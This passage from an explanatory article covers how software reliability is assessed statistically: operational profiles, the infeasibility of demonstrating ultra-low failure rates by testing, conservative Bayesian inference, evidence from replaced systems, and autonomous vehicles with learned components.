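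These numbers also hold only if the tests match the operational profile. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 successful tests divided among five types of demand. If that division matches real use, the failure probability is below about 1 in 1,000 with 95 per cent confidence. But only six of the tests were of the rarest type, which the engineers expected to make up 0.2 per cent of demands. Six successes are consistent with a failure probability of up to 39 per cent on that type. If that type makes up 10.2 per cent of demands instead, the limit on the overall failure probability rises to about 1 in 25, 40 times higher.

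The remedy is to run more tests of the types whose frequency is in doubt. If any type might be up to 10 percentage points more common than expected, 300 extra tests of the rarest type would keep the limit from rising more than about 2.3-fold. Adding 300 tests of every type would keep the limit at 1 in 1,000. Engineers who didn't want to forecast the shares could test every type as thoroughly as if it were the only one. With five types and a limit of 1 in 10,000, that would take about 230,000 tests instead of 46,050. The result would hold for any mix of the five types, provided the tests of each type were representative of it.

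### Failure rates too low to test for

Some requirements are far stricter, such as the common one for civil aircraft of less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) thought this reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft in service for 30 years would still have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure. However, they concluded that nobody could show that complex software met such a requirement.

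In the same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* calculated how long testing would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight would run for more than 1.1 million years on average before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

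A possible shortcut is to correct each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli examined, correcting the first six faults reduced a program's failures from nearly every input to fewer than 1 in 1,000. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the standard for flight software, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later ones take longer to find and make less difference when removed. In one study of large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

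Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that run slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the testing time falls from more than a million years to about 16 months. Testing can't be shortened this way for flight control software, which handles ten or more inputs a second.

Faster computers have since made longer tests possible. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), a look back at their earlier paper, mentions a proposed British reactor whose protection system was allowed a failure probability of one in a billion. Showing this with 99 per cent confidence would take about 4.6 billion successful tests, which a simulator running 1,000 a second could finish in 53 days. But they point out that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the program that checks the results is reliable.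 If there is a 1 per cent chance that it cannot detect a failure, billions of successes won't reduce that chance, because a faulty checker would report successes too.

### The worst prior that fits a few beliefs

Any realistic prior for a complex new system must allow for a very high failure probability. *Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) gives the example of the Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight because of a design fault that made failure certain. But an engineer who assumed the highest possible failure probability would reject every new system, including those that were probably reliable.

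Bishop and colleagues proposed a compromise, now called *conservative Bayesian inference*. The assessor states only one or two beliefs about the failure probability, and the method finds the prior that fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic answer. This is again a worst-case average over a set of priors, but the priors are over the system's failure probability instead of its inputs.

Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 1 in 10,000 and can say nothing more. Call this limit y and the remaining doubt x, so y is 0.0001 and x is 0.01. In the worst prior, the 99 per cent sits exactly at the limit, and the 1 per cent of doubt means certain failure. The expected failure probability is then

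$$(1-x)\,y + x \;=\; x + y - xy \;=\; 0.0101,$$

or about 1 in 99. The doubt accounts for almost all of it. For the expected value to be as low as 1 in 1,000, the assessor would need to be 99.91 per cent confident in the limit of 1 in 10,000.

A single successful test rules out certain failure, so the 1 per cent of doubt must move to some lower value, z. After n successful tests, Bayes' rule gives an expected failure probability of

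$$\frac{(1-x)\,y\,(1-y)^n + x\,z\,(1-z)^n}{(1-x)(1-y)^n + x\,(1-z)^n},$$

and the method chooses the z that makes this largest. If z is high, the system would probably have failed a test already, and if it is low, it adds little to the average. The worst value is in between, at slightly more than 1/(n + 1).

| Successful tests | Worst value of z | Highest expected failure probability |
|---|---|---|
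| 0 | 1 | 1 in 99 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 in 380 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1 in 2,200 |
| 100 | 0.010 | 1 in 7,300 |
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 1 in 9,600 |

The assessor needs far fewer tests than the 46,050 required to support a limit of 1 in 10,000 by testing alone, because the assessor was already 99 per cent confident in that limit and the tests only had to address the remaining 1 per cent of doubt. Somebody who doubts the original judgement has no reason to accept the smaller number of tests.

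However many tests succeed, the result never falls below 1 in 10,000, because the worst prior puts no probability below the limit. Most engineers would find this too cautious after a million successes. Bishop and colleagues suggest that the assessor also state a probability that the software has no faults. In one of their examples, an expert is 99 per cent confident that the failure probability is at most 5 in 10,000. After 1,000 successful tests, the highest expected failure probability is 5.04 in 10,000. It falls to 1.89 in 10,000 if the expert also gives a 50 per cent chance that the software has no faults, and to 0.32 in 10,000 if the expert gives a 90 per cent chance.

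They think experts would be more comfortable with a probability that a program has no faults than with a probability that a faulty program fails extremely rarely. A program may be simple enough for its developers to prove much of it correct, which is direct evidence that it has no faults. It is harder to say what evidence would show that a complicated program has faults but fails only once in a billion demands.

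Treating the expected failure probability as the true one also gives a cautious estimate of how long a system will last. Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that a system is perfect and a 1 per cent chance that it always fails. Its expected failure probability is 1 per cent. A system that failed on 1 per cent of demands would have a 37 per cent chance of surviving 100 of them, but this one has a 99 per cent chance. Strigini and Wright prove that, for a single system with a fixed but unknown failure probability, this method never overestimates the chance of survival, though it can when several components are combined.

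### Evidence from an older system

A new system often replaces one that has worked well for years. Engineers sometimes treat the failure probabilities of the old and new systems as independent draws from one distribution, which they estimate from past systems. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, object that this requires a full prior over the possible distributions, as well as good evidence that the systems and their uses are alike (the problem of choosing a reference class). They start instead from the belief, already used by regulators, that the new system is no worse than the old one. For example, the US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified approval process for medical devices that are "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and French law requires changes to a railway to leave it at least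 as safe as before.

Even perfect knowledge of the old system doesn't help much before the new one is tested. Suppose the old system fails on exactly 1 in 1,000 demands, and the assessor is 90 per cent confident that the new one is no worse. The remaining 10 per cent leaves open the possibility that the new system fails on every demand, so its expected failure probability could be as high as 10.1 per cent.

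The table shows what tests of the new system add. In every row but the first, the assessor is 99 per cent confident that the old system's failure probability is at most 1 in 1,000. The first row uses no information about the old system and treats every failure probability as equally likely.

| Beliefs before testing | After 10 tests | After 1,000 tests | After 10,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every failure probability equally likely | 83,000 | 998 | 100 |
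| 90% sure the new system is no worse | 5,130 | 1,040 | 1,000 |
| Same, and 50% sure the old system is perfect | 4,700 | 360 | 37 |
| 99% sure the new system is no worse, 95% sure the old one is perfect | 750 | 23 | 2.3 |

*Highest expected failures per million demands, if every test succeeds. The first row gives the expected number under its single prior.*

The belief that the new system is no worse than the old one helps a great deal after ten tests, but after 1,000 it does no better than the ignorance prior, and after 10,000 it does ten times worse. The result can't fall below 1,000 per million unless there is some chance that the old system is perfect. With an even chance of perfection, 10,000 tests are as useful as about 27,000 would be under the ignorance prior. With the beliefs in the last row, 1,000 tests are as useful as about 43,000 would be under that prior, but these beliefs already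 imply at least a 94 per cent chance that the new system is perfect.

Littlewood and colleagues prove that using the distribution for an old system as the prior for a new one can be too optimistic, even when the new system is certainly no worse. Suppose the old system is equally likely to be perfect or to fail half the time. If the same is true of the new one, ten successful tests reduce its expected failure probability to about 1 in 2,000, because a system that failed half the time would almost certainly have failed at least one of them. But suppose the developers have improved the bad version so that it fails only a tenth of the time. A bad system is then much more likely to pass all ten tests, and the expected failure probability after ten successes is about 1 in 39.

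A good record for the old system can weaken the case for the new one. *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives a formula for the lowest confidence an assessor can have in a new system after both systems have run without failure. Suppose the assessor is 80 per cent sure of each system that it fails on at most 1 in 10,000 demands, and 90 per cent sure that both the old system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 and the new one is no worse. Before either system has a record, the assessor can be at least 90 per cent confident that the new system fails on at most 1 in 1,000 demands. If the old system then handles 10,000 demands without failure and the new one remains untested, this minimum confidence falls to 72 per cent. The record makes it more likely that the old system is excellent, and under the worst-case prior,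 the new system is worse than the old one when the old one is excellent.

Salako and colleagues avoid this by also assuming that the chance of an improvement is the same however good the old system was. The old system's record then doesn't affect the confidence in an improvement. But the assumption is doubtful for a system that was already nearly perfect, because there is little left to improve and changes can still introduce new faults.

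### Autonomous vehicles and learned components

A self-driving car would have to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that it has no more than one per 100 million miles, roughly the rate for American drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) therefore developed a version of conservative Bayesian inference that includes what engineers know about a car's design before it goes on the road.

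Suppose the design justifies 99 per cent confidence that the car meets the target. By the simpler method of Bishop and colleagues, about 3.7 million miles without a fatal crash would then reduce the highest expected rate to 1.1 per 100 million miles. Justifying the 99 per cent is the difficult part. If a regulator doesn't accept it, the company still needs 300 million miles, and a substantial change to the software may mean starting again.

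Successive miles may not be independent tests, because a car that drives the same road every day meets many of the same conditions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, let the assessor state how much they doubt that the tests are independent, then find the lowest confidence in the car's reliability consistent with that doubt.

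Engineers usually can't claim that a component that learns from examples, such as a car's pedestrian detector, has a chance of being perfect, because they already know it makes mistakes. Its failure probability can also depend heavily on the operational profile, as GPT-4o's did in the reading tests described earlier.

Whether a retrained version is an improvement can depend on the profile. Suppose retraining lowers a component's error rate on daytime images from 2 to 1 per cent but raises it on night-time images from 4 to 8 per cent. If a tenth of the images are taken at night, the overall rate falls from 2.2 to 1.7 per cent. If half of them are, it rises from 3 to 4.5 per cent. An assessor who claims that the new version is no worse is therefore also making a claim about where and when people will use it.

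### How much depends on the assessor's judgement?

Conservative Bayesian inference is only as cautious as the beliefs the assessor puts into it. Bishop and colleagues accept that experts find it hard to state even one or two such beliefs and are very poor at judging extreme probabilities. Alpert and Raiffa's experiments suggest that experts may also be overconfident. Suppose the assessor in the first example should have had 20 per cent doubt instead of 1 per cent. After 10 successful tests, the highest expected failure probability is 81 in 10,000 instead of 4.5 in 10,000. After 1,000 tests, it is 1.8 in 10,000 instead of 1.04 in 10,000. Overconfidence therefore matters most when a system has had little testing, which is also when the assessor relies most on judgement.

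The usual reply is that one stated belief is easier to defend than a complete prior. Littlewood and colleagues think an assessor can much more easily justify at least 80 per cent confidence that the failure probability is below 1 in 1,000 than one exact probability distribution for it. Regulators also rely on judgement when nobody states a number. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that users of IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, still couldn't agree on what reliability to infer when developers had followed the recommended practices.

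Some engineers reject such probabilities altogether. They think no one can estimate the effects of unknown design faults, and that asking companies for a figure wastes money and encourages self-deception. Others have used the 1993 argument to defend certifying aircraft software without a figure, since nobody could demonstrate the required one. Littlewood and Strigini answer that the two groups disagree about which practices would lead to fewer accidents, and that this is a question about probabilities. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* argues more modestly that a figure is useful and can sometimes be obtained, but probably not in every case, so standards are unlikely to demand one.

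Littlewood and Strigini also deny that they ever set a fixed limit on the reliability engineers can demonstrate, although other writers often attribute to them a limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The evidence engineers can collect varies greatly between systems, because a protection system may consist of a few lines of code while air traffic control depends on a vast network of programs. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, Littlewood and Strigini think regulators should either keep the system out of service or openly accept a higher risk, at least for its first years of use.
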